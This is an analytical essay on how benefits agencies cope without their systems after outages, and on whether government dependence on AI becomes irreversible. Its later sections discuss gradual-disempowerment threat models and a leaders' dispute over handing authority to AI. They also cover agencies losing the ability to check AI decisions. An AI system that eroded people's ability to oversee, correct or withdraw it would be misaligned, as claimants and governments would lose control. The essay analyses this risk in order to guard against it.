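The outage probably did little harm to most people who wanted to claim Universal Credit. A new claimant normally waits about five weeks for a first payment, and the online service was down for only three full working days. But people without money often need an advance, a loan against that first payment, and they had to get through by phone or visit a jobcentre. The 600 extra staff could help only some of them. If each call took 15 minutes, they could answer about 16,800 calls in a seven-hour day, or one for every 500 of the 8.4 million people on Universal Credit.

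It is unclear whether staff decided any claims by hand, because the department's public statement, the minister's answer and the guidance from Citizens Advice do not mention it. According to Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2026), Timms said in June 2026 that the department offers telephone claims, printed letters and help from trained staff to people who cannot use the internet. But an official who takes a claim by phone presumably types it into the same system, so these options may fail when the system does. Consistent with this, Citizens Advice told people during the attack to claim the three disability benefits by phone but did not suggest it for new Universal Credit claims.

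Staff did take over some smaller tasks. Self-employed people, who normally report their earnings online, could ring the helpline or go to a jobcentre instead. Staff then had to record the earnings and, if the calculation system was also down, work out the effect on the next payment.

Deferring other work created complications. People reporting a death through Tell Us Once need a reference number from the registrar, and Citizens Advice warned that a number might expire before the service returned. The registrar, who works for a local authority, would then have to issue a new one. An agency that defers work should extend every such deadline on the first day, including those that other organisations administer.

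Procedures seem to have been the first of the five parts of fallback capacity to fail at the DWP. The department had staff, and its records apparently survived, but for several services it gave the public no way to start a case while the website was down. It may next have run short of people, because officials who cannot check identities online have to check them in interviews or suspend some checks, as they did during the pandemic.

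### The union's claims about staffing

A week before the attack, the Public and Commercial Services Union (PCS), which represents more than 40,000 of the department's workers, published a survey of its members there. Of the 4,744 respondents, 76.6 percent said there were not enough staff, according to Disability News Service's *Union report exposes how staffing crisis at DWP is harming ‘vulnerable’ claimants* (2026). Respondents said that time pressure was causing mistakes and that vulnerable claimants were being sanctioned inappropriately. The department replied that it kept workloads and staffing under review and that most of its staff felt valued.

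The union has an interest in higher staffing, and at most about 12 percent of its members in the department responded to the survey. Members with complaints were probably more likely to respond. The survey therefore cannot show how understaffed the department is, and it included no question about who could decide a claim without a computer.

One respondent, who works on Universal Credit in a jobcentre, said jobcentres were increasingly handling cases by phone or directing people to online services. If that is common, people who would once have seen an official had been moved to the service that then went down. If the department took the 600 extra phone staff from claims work, it decided fewer claims so that it could answer more calls.

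### Months without records

Hackney, a London borough council, suffered a ransomware attack in October 2020. Ransomware encrypts an organisation's files, and the attackers demand money for the key to unlock them. Hackney's newer cloud services survived, but it lost older systems, including the one its housing benefit service relied on. For months the council could not handle claims and changes in claimants' circumstances normally. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, reprimanded the council in July 2024. The regulator found that the attackers had encrypted 440,000 files and affected at least 280,000 people, and that some services were not back to normal until 2022.

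Missing records were the first problem at Hackney council after the attack. The benefits officers still worked there, and they still had the rules, because the housing benefit regulations are national and public. But to change an existing award, an officer needs to know the rent, the household's income and how much the council already pays.

South Korea permanently lost some government records in a fire at its Daejeon data centre in September 2025. The fire started among lithium-ion batteries that workers were moving. The interior ministry first counted 647 affected systems and later 709, of which the fire had directly damaged 96. The last of them returned only around the end of the year. G-Drive, an online store where about 125,000 officials kept working files, held 858 terabytes of data that had no backup. The government said G-Drive was too large to back up elsewhere.

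Korean newspapers reported that the Ministry of Personnel Management suffered most, because it had told its staff to keep all their work on G-Drive. Staff had to rebuild files from their own computers, emails and printed copies. A separate system also held formally approved documents, so the government mostly lost drafts, notes and supporting material. An official could still read the final decision in a case but might no longer be able to learn why a colleague had made it.

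Some public services continued by hand. When the national website for booking cremations failed, bereaved families contacted crematoria directly, since cremations could not wait until the data centre reopened. They could do this because each crematorium could see its own bookings and had the authority to accept new ones. A benefits office that cannot see claimants' records or authorise payments cannot take over from the centre in this way.

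### Lost records or lost skill

In both of the longer cases, lost records explain the early trouble better than lost skill does. Even a council with excellent manual caseworkers would have struggled in Hackney's position, because caseworkers cannot amend an award without knowing its amount. Skill cannot restore a burnt file either, though experienced staff may remember what it contained or who else has a copy.

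This does not show that the staff had kept their skills. Staff without files never reach the difficult parts of a claim, so any loss of skill can go unnoticed. The DWP's deferrals had a similar effect, because caseworkers who are not asked to decide claims by hand do not show whether they can. None of these organisations seems to have measured how fast or how accurately its staff worked without the system before it failed, so a slow recovery could have several causes.

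Comparing new claims with changes to existing awards would help show whether delays come from missing records or from a shortage of staff who know the rules. An officer needs little from the old system to decide a new claim, because the claimant can bring a tenancy agreement, payslips and bank details, but changing an existing award depends heavily on the old records. If missing records are the only problem, staff should still be able to decide new claims while changes stall. New claims will stall too if there are too few staff or they have forgotten the rules. The comparison is imperfect because staff also need a way to pay people and to check that nobody is claiming twice.

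A backlog that persists after the records system is restored is weaker evidence of lost skill than it may seem. The invented agency clears only 200 old claims a day once its system is back, so even perfectly trained staff would need months to catch up after a long outage.

Records are relatively easy to protect, because an agency does not need to copy everything. Suppose an agency has 100,000 current claimants and keeps about a page of text on each, with their name, address, bank details, last award and the facts behind it. At two kilobytes a page, that comes to 200 megabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Staff could make a new encrypted copy every evening and store it offline, away from the data centre, so that attackers could not reach it over the network and a fire at the centre would not destroy it. Scanned evidence would take far more space, but urgent cases can often start without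 it.

Once the agency has this copy, it will next run short of trained staff or skills. An agency that has fixed its records and assumes it is ready may find in its first long outage that only 30 staff know how to use those records.

### How the length of an outage changes the problem

The hypothetical agency receives 2,000 claims a day and can decide 1,120 by hand if all 120 staff process claims and each claim takes 45 minutes. The table compares deferring every claim with processing claims by hand.

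| Working days without the system | Claims waiting if it defers everything | Working days to clear them | Claims waiting if staff work by hand | Working days to clear them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6,000 | 30 | 2,640 | 13 |
| 10 | 20,000 | 100 | 8,800 | 44 |
| 60 | 120,000 | 600 | 52,800 | 264 |

In a three-day outage, the agency can reasonably defer claims as long as someone helps the 1,500 claimants who have no income. After 60 days, 30,000 claimants would be in that position, and clearing the whole backlog would take more than two years. Backdated payments would replace the benefits they missed, but would not reverse an eviction or refund the interest on a loan.

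Paying existing claimants the last known amount also becomes less accurate the longer the outage lasts. If 3 percent of awards should change each month, about 3 percent are wrong after one month and 17 percent after six. For 100,000 claimants, that is roughly 17,000 wrong payments, which staff would have to correct when the system returned.

Staff can work longer hours at first. If the 120 caseworkers work nine productive hours a day instead of seven, they decide 1,440 claims a day instead of 1,120. Suppose that after a month, a tenth of them are off sick and the rest need 55 minutes per claim because they are tired. They would then decide about 1,060 a day, fewer than before the overtime began. An agency that expects a long outage should therefore save overtime for urgent claims and rotate it among staff.

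Training has the opposite pattern, slowing decisions at first and speeding them up later. Suppose the agency borrows 60 people from other departments and assigns 12 caseworkers to train them for 20 working days. It loses 112 decisions a day during training, or 2,240 in all. Afterwards the recruits, taking an hour per claim, decide 420 claims a day and make up the loss in little more than five days. The training is therefore worthwhile only if the outage lasts longer than about 25 working days. In a 60-day outage, it would reduce the backlog by about 14,600 claims.

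Nobody knows on the first day how long an outage will last. Two days into the DWP attack, Inquisitr reported that there was no date for restoring the online services. A sensible compromise is to decide at the end of the first week whether to start training. If the technicians cannot then give a credible date within the month, the agency should start, because stopping the training early wastes little compared with starting it a month late.

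The length of an outage also affects how much deskilling matters. Suppose the agency's caseworkers are out of practice and initially need an hour for each claim, but improve steadily until they are back to 45 minutes after 20 working days. Their lack of practice makes no difference if the outage is so short that the agency defers everything. In a ten-day outage, their slow start adds about 2,100 claims to the backlog, an increase of 24 percent. In a 60-day outage, it adds 2,800 claims, an increase of 5 percent, because they have relearned the work by the end of the first month.

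Lost skill would then do the most damage in outages lasting one to about six weeks, which are too long to wait out and too short for retraining to be worthwhile. But that depends on how quickly people relearn. The Finnish accountants who lost their software were still improving after two years. If the agency's caseworkers did not get any faster, a 60-day outage would leave the backlog 16,800 claims, or 32 percent, larger.

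An agency can find out which of these describes its own staff the next time it has to work by hand. It should time every claim from the first morning and have a second person rework a small sample from each week. It should also record when missing files stop a caseworker, so that waiting for records does not count as slow work. If similar claims take an hour in the first week and 45 minutes in the fourth, and the forms and rules have not changed, most of the extra 15 minutes probably came from lack of practice.

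## Whether a government's dependence on AI can become irreversible

An agency may have to work without its software during a sixty-day outage, but it may also want to stop using an AI system permanently because the system treats people unfairly or the supplier has tripled its price. Whether it can stop depends on what returning to human work would require.

### Degrees of reversibility

| What going back takes | People | Records and rules | Workload |
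|---|---|---|---|
| A switch | Enough practised staff | Usable copies outside the system | Staff can meet it now |
| A season of retraining | Several people who can teach the work | Usable copies outside the system | Staff can meet it after some hiring |
| A new generation of staff | Almost nobody who can teach the work | Gaps that someone must reconstruct | Staff could meet it in several years |
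| More than society would bear | Too few, however well trained | May be complete | More than the government could hire people to do |

An agency can find where it falls in this table by testing each of its functions. To learn whether anyone can still train others, it can ask people who say they know the work to each teach two colleagues, then check whether those colleagues can decide a set of closed cases without the software.

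How quickly an agency can return to working by hand depends heavily on how many trainers it has. The invented agency needs 215 people to decide all its daily claims by hand. If one trainer can teach five people a month, 12 trainers could teach enough staff in about four months. Three would take 15 months, and one would take more than three and a half years, unless the recruits soon became good enough to teach. With no trainers, someone would first have to work out the job from the regulations and old files. The Finnish accountants who had to do this were still improving after about two years.

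The agency can test its records and rules by disconnecting a team from the system for a day and asking it to recalculate 20 existing awards using only what the agency keeps elsewhere. If the team cannot find the last award or the rule behind it, retraining staff will not be enough to restore work by hand.

The workload test compares the number of people an agency would need to do its work by hand with the number it could find. An agency with 120 caseworkers could plausibly borrow or hire another 95. If cheap software had let its intake grow to 20,000 claims a day, it would need more than 2,100 people and might never find them. The result also depends on how much of the service people must provide. The same agency needs only 54 people to decide its 500 urgent claims, so it might be able to return those to manual processing immediately, even if the rest would take years.

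### The argument for irreversible dependence

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power, and that this loss could be "effectively irreversible". In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) reaches a similar conclusion even for AI that acts in people's best interests.

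1. Agencies automate because it is cheaper.
2. People lose abilities they no longer use.
3. Workloads and laws grow to fit the machine.
4. Stopping the machine would then harm the public at once.
5. Governments therefore lose the practical power to refuse AI or withdraw it, even if they keep the legal right.

Kulveit and colleagues list motives besides cost for automating government work. Software works at all hours, applies a policy consistently and does not build its own power base, as officials can. They also think skills may decline before automation arrives, because employers and workers stop investing in abilities they expect machines to replace. Laws could become so complicated that citizens need AI to deal with them, and officials might need more AI to review the first AI's work.

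Krook adds that institutions built around machine decisions would come to resist decisions made by humans. He compares this to a conservatorship, in which a court lets a guardian run an adult's affairs. It took the singer Britney Spears 13 years to get out of hers.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that automation could weaken a check on government as well as reduce spare capacity. States have served their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and officials can refuse orders. A government that no longer needed caseworkers would lose people who might object to an unlawful order to cut off benefits.

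### Testing the premises

Governments automate to save money, as Canada, Indiana and Rhode Island did, but they can reverse course when the results disappoint. Indiana ended its contract with IBM about two years after the first counties switched to the new system. Kulveit and colleagues argue that organisations which resist automation will eventually lose out to those that don't. This is persuasive for companies and armies, but a benefits office has no competitor that could take its claimants. Its pressure to automate comes mostly from its budget, and a legislature can relieve that by paying for more staff.

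Public anger can also reverse a policy. Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that strengthens the trend and leave out resistance and conflict, which could slow or reverse it. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal supports this objection, since the cabinet resigned over it in January 2021. But the tax authority had used its algorithm from 2013 to 2019, so resistance may come only after years of harm.

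There is reasonable evidence that unused skills decay, though nobody has measured how fast this happens to caseworkers. How quickly people relearn a skill may matter more than how quickly they lose it. In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, Lambiotte (2026) models people who work either with AI or by their own skill and who tend to copy whoever does better. If a full expert's work is worth 1, a group of experts adopts AI only when work done with AI is worth more than 1. Once everyone relies on AI and has lost the skill, however, the group goes back only if the value of AI work falls below about 0.32, because anyone who tries to work alone starts with no skill. Between those two values, the group keeps whichever method it already uses.

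In this model, doubling the speed of relearning raises the point of return from 0.32 to 0.49, which makes returning to manual work easier. Changing the speed of forgetting does not move that point, but faster forgetting lets a smaller share of AI users make the whole group dependent. A temporary rise in the value of AI work can also cause lasting dependence. In one simulation, that value doubled from 0.6 to 1.2 and later fell back. If people reconsidered their choice about once a week, a rise lasting roughly 16 weeks was enough to leave the group dependent on AI afterwards. An agency should therefore be wary of a supplier's low introductory price.

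Lambiotte also finds that skill held by people who still work without AI helps a return to manual work about three times as much as the same skill held by AI users, whose skill keeps fading. This supports keeping one team that always works by hand. But the model uses no data from real workplaces, and a minister can order an agency to stop using a system without waiting for its staff to copy one another. The finding about relearning probably still applies to agencies, because staff have to relearn the work whoever makes the decision.

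*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) offers a more pessimistic model, in which people need some remaining skill to relearn. When AI reaches about 85 percent of human ability, skill collapses abruptly, and Park and colleagues call this practically irreversible. Requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks unaided nearly doubled the skill that remained.

Park and colleagues' equation gives less support to the word "irreversible" than they suggest. Under the equation, people who stopped using AI altogether and practised full-time would still recover, though they would take about 3.4 times as long to regain half of full skill from nothing as from a fifth of full skill. The data are also thin, because the rate of forgetting in each of four fields is set from a single result, and one of these results comes from the inconclusive Polish colonoscopy study.

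The premise that workloads and laws expand to match what automation can handle has the least evidence. Denmark has been simplifying its laws to suit automation, and Queensland Health had some 24,000 combinations of pay rules long before generative AI. But a simple example shows how such growth could happen. Suppose the invented agency has 100,000 claimants and recalculates each award once a year, which takes 15 minutes by hand and requires about 14 people in total. If the legislature then ties awards to monthly earnings because the software can handle this at no extra cost, doing the work by hand would require about 170 people. Weekly earnings would require about 740.

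A legislature can limit this growth by asking, before it passes such a rule, how the agency would apply it by hand. It could also write a simpler rule for emergencies, such as paying the last known amount for three months, though few laws seem to include one.

A government that depends completely on software to pay benefits can still keep the power to withdraw many of its most dangerous systems, because stopping them would not harm the public at once. People go hungry within days if a payment system stops, but a system that accuses people of fraud is much easier to switch off. Australia's robodebt program and Michigan's MiDAS would have done less harm if the authorities had stopped them sooner.

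Even if all four premises hold, they show only that a government could not stop using AI overnight, not that its dependence is irreversible. It might still phase AI out over five years by training staff, simplifying the rules and moving one type of claim at a time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause catastrophes, warns against treating a failure to recover within a limited period as proof that recovery is impossible. Canada's Phoenix backlog, for example, has lasted more than ten years, but the government still plans to replace the system by 2031.

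A supplier that knows a government needs five years to stop using its system can raise its price every year until then. The government may also fail to notice that it should leave. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) describes a trap in which it still makes sense for each person to delegate work to AI while errors spread and people become less able to judge the results. An agency in that position might never start to leave, because nobody there could show that the system was wrong.

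The most worrying version of the argument that dependence on AI can become irreversible is more about agencies losing the ability to check AI decisions than about losing spare caseworkers. That loss is also the easiest to guard against, because a few people who regularly decide a random sample of cases without AI can provide the evidence for those checks.

### What remains after a system is withdrawn

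Switching a system off does not return an agency to the way it was. Frimpong calls what is left "AI debris" and divides it into six kinds: lost public trust, responsibility that nobody accepts, lost skill, contaminated records, procedures designed around the missing system, and harm that nobody has put right. Each kind comes with a question for an auditor, which for lost skill is whether staff could competently do the original task today without the system.

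Errors that AI leaves in an agency's records can undermine a return to manual work, even if the agency has kept every file. Suppose an agency withdraws a model that labelled 3,000 claimants "high risk", 2,000 of them wrongly, but leaves the labels in their files. Caseworkers who see the labels may demand extra proof, so those 2,000 people could still be affected by the model's mistakes after it is withdrawn. The agency can prevent this by marking every entry that software produces, so that staff can find and remove it later.

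An agency can keep following procedures written for an AI model after the model is gone. If its instructions require a risk score before a claim can move forward, someone may invent a rough substitute for the score.

Frimpong's evidence shows that debris is possible, but not how common it is. One of his two cases is a hiring tool that learned to mark down women's applications and that Amazon later abandoned. He concedes that no independent account shows how the tool affected Amazon's later hiring. His other case, from the Netherlands, is better documented. In 2021, two years after the algorithm went out of use, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

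Frimpong proposes a checklist for withdrawing a system. The agency would preserve a record of the system's decisions, audit its data, assess what its staff can still do, offer redress and name an official responsible for the remaining problems. He doubts many organisations would do this voluntarily, because they would be producing evidence against themselves. Regulators or purchasing contracts would have to require it, with some protection for people who report failures honestly.

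Once an AI system has failed, it is probably too late to start planning a return to manual work. In The Regulatory Review, Karanicolas recommends that agencies assessing an AI system also plan how they would retire it, and that they let the public comment before any irreversible change. Overconfidence in AI and reluctance to write off money already spent make it hard to judge a system fairly once it is running. A retirement plan for the invented agency could list its trainers and the location of its offline records, and estimate how many months and how much money a return to manual work would take. If the estimated time rises from four months to 15, the agency is losing its ability to return to manual work, but it can still do something about it.

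### Objections and replies

Irreversible dependence on a technology is not always a reason for alarm. No country could give up electricity without enormous suffering, yet hardly anyone thinks depending on it was a mistake. Government also depends irreversibly on ordinary computers for some work, such as running a national population register.

Electricity is a reassuring example partly because everyone notices when it fails. Engineers understand the grid and can repair it, and hospitals keep generators. Electricity also doesn't decide who deserves a benefit, whereas an AI system that does can keep running while it wrongly refuses people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that earlier technologies took over narrow tasks and left people to decide how to use the results. A calculator does the arithmetic, for example, but a person has to know what to add up. Park and colleagues similarly find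 that skill collapses sooner when a tool covers more kinds of work.

Some uses of AI handle routine processing rather than work that needs a caseworker's judgment. For software that reads scanned payslips, an agency could arrange a second supplier and a plan for outages, much as it would for electricity, and reserve the staff it keeps trained to work by hand for decisions about eligibility.

When a model fails, a rival model can often replace it. If two models are each unavailable 1 percent of the time and their failures are unrelated, both will be down at the same time for less than an hour a year. If a tenth of each model's failures also affect the other, that rises to more than nine hours, which most benefits offices could still tolerate. A backup model is therefore a good way to handle outages, and probably cheaper than keeping hundreds of caseworkers.

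Replacing one model with another restores the service but not people's ability to judge it. To choose between two models that give different answers about self-employed claimants, the agency needs people who know the right answers. A flaw shared by all the models is worse, because they will all give the same wrong answer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes this kind of shared weakness from a failure that spreads from one service to the next. If every available model misapplies a new rule on childcare costs in the same way, benefits offices across the country could underpay people without any of their systems failing.

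AI might also teach people the work again, which could change the outlook considerably because the speed of relearning determines the point of return in Lambiotte's model. Park and colleagues note that in Bastani and colleagues' study of high school students, a tutor that gave hints but withheld answers eliminated the fall in unaided scores. A tutor that could invent a thousand practice claims would help an agency with only three trainers.

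But someone still has to check what the tutor teaches. If it gets the childcare rule wrong, a new generation of caseworkers will too. The tutor would also have to work during the emergency, perhaps on a separate computer with a stored copy of the model. And the agency has to allow time for practice without AI.

A serious objection is that agencies run by people have also failed the public. British officials underpaid pensioners for decades, and American states mishandled many applications for food assistance. Krook describes a similar argument about driving, citing insurance data in which Waymo's driverless cars had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers. If AI decided benefit claims that much better than people do, insisting on human decisions would hurt claimants.

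Krook replies that nothing can compensate for a loss of autonomy. That seems too strong for a benefits office. A claimant who receives the right amount in a day instead of a month has probably gained control over their life, whoever did the calculation. A better reply is that an agency can use the more accurate system and remain able to stop using it. Regular practice at working by hand costs little as long as the agency employs the staff anyway. If it no longer needs most of them, it has to weigh the cost of keeping them against what else the money could do for claimants.

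### The dispute among AI companies in November 2026

The heads of several AI companies argued in public that month about handing decisions to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited unnamed sources in reporting for Axios that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think people will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the idea "terrible", according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, for Newsweek.

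The day the report appeared, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that the report had confused AI governing society with AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. Axios stood by its report. In a second article, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Castro notes that the leaders' stated positions may be closer than their rhetoric suggests. All of them sell systems that automate more and more work, so each has a commercial reason to sound reassuring.

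Amodei's distinction is hard to apply to a benefits office. Each award is a task, but 2,000 awards a day are also a large part of how a government treats people who have no money. An agency could hand over one type of claim at a time, each for a good reason, and end up unable to take any of them back, even though no minister ever chose to let AI govern. Promises of human control do not prevent this. A legislator who hears one could ask the agency how many of tomorrow's claims its staff could decide without the system, and how many months it would take before they could decide them all.
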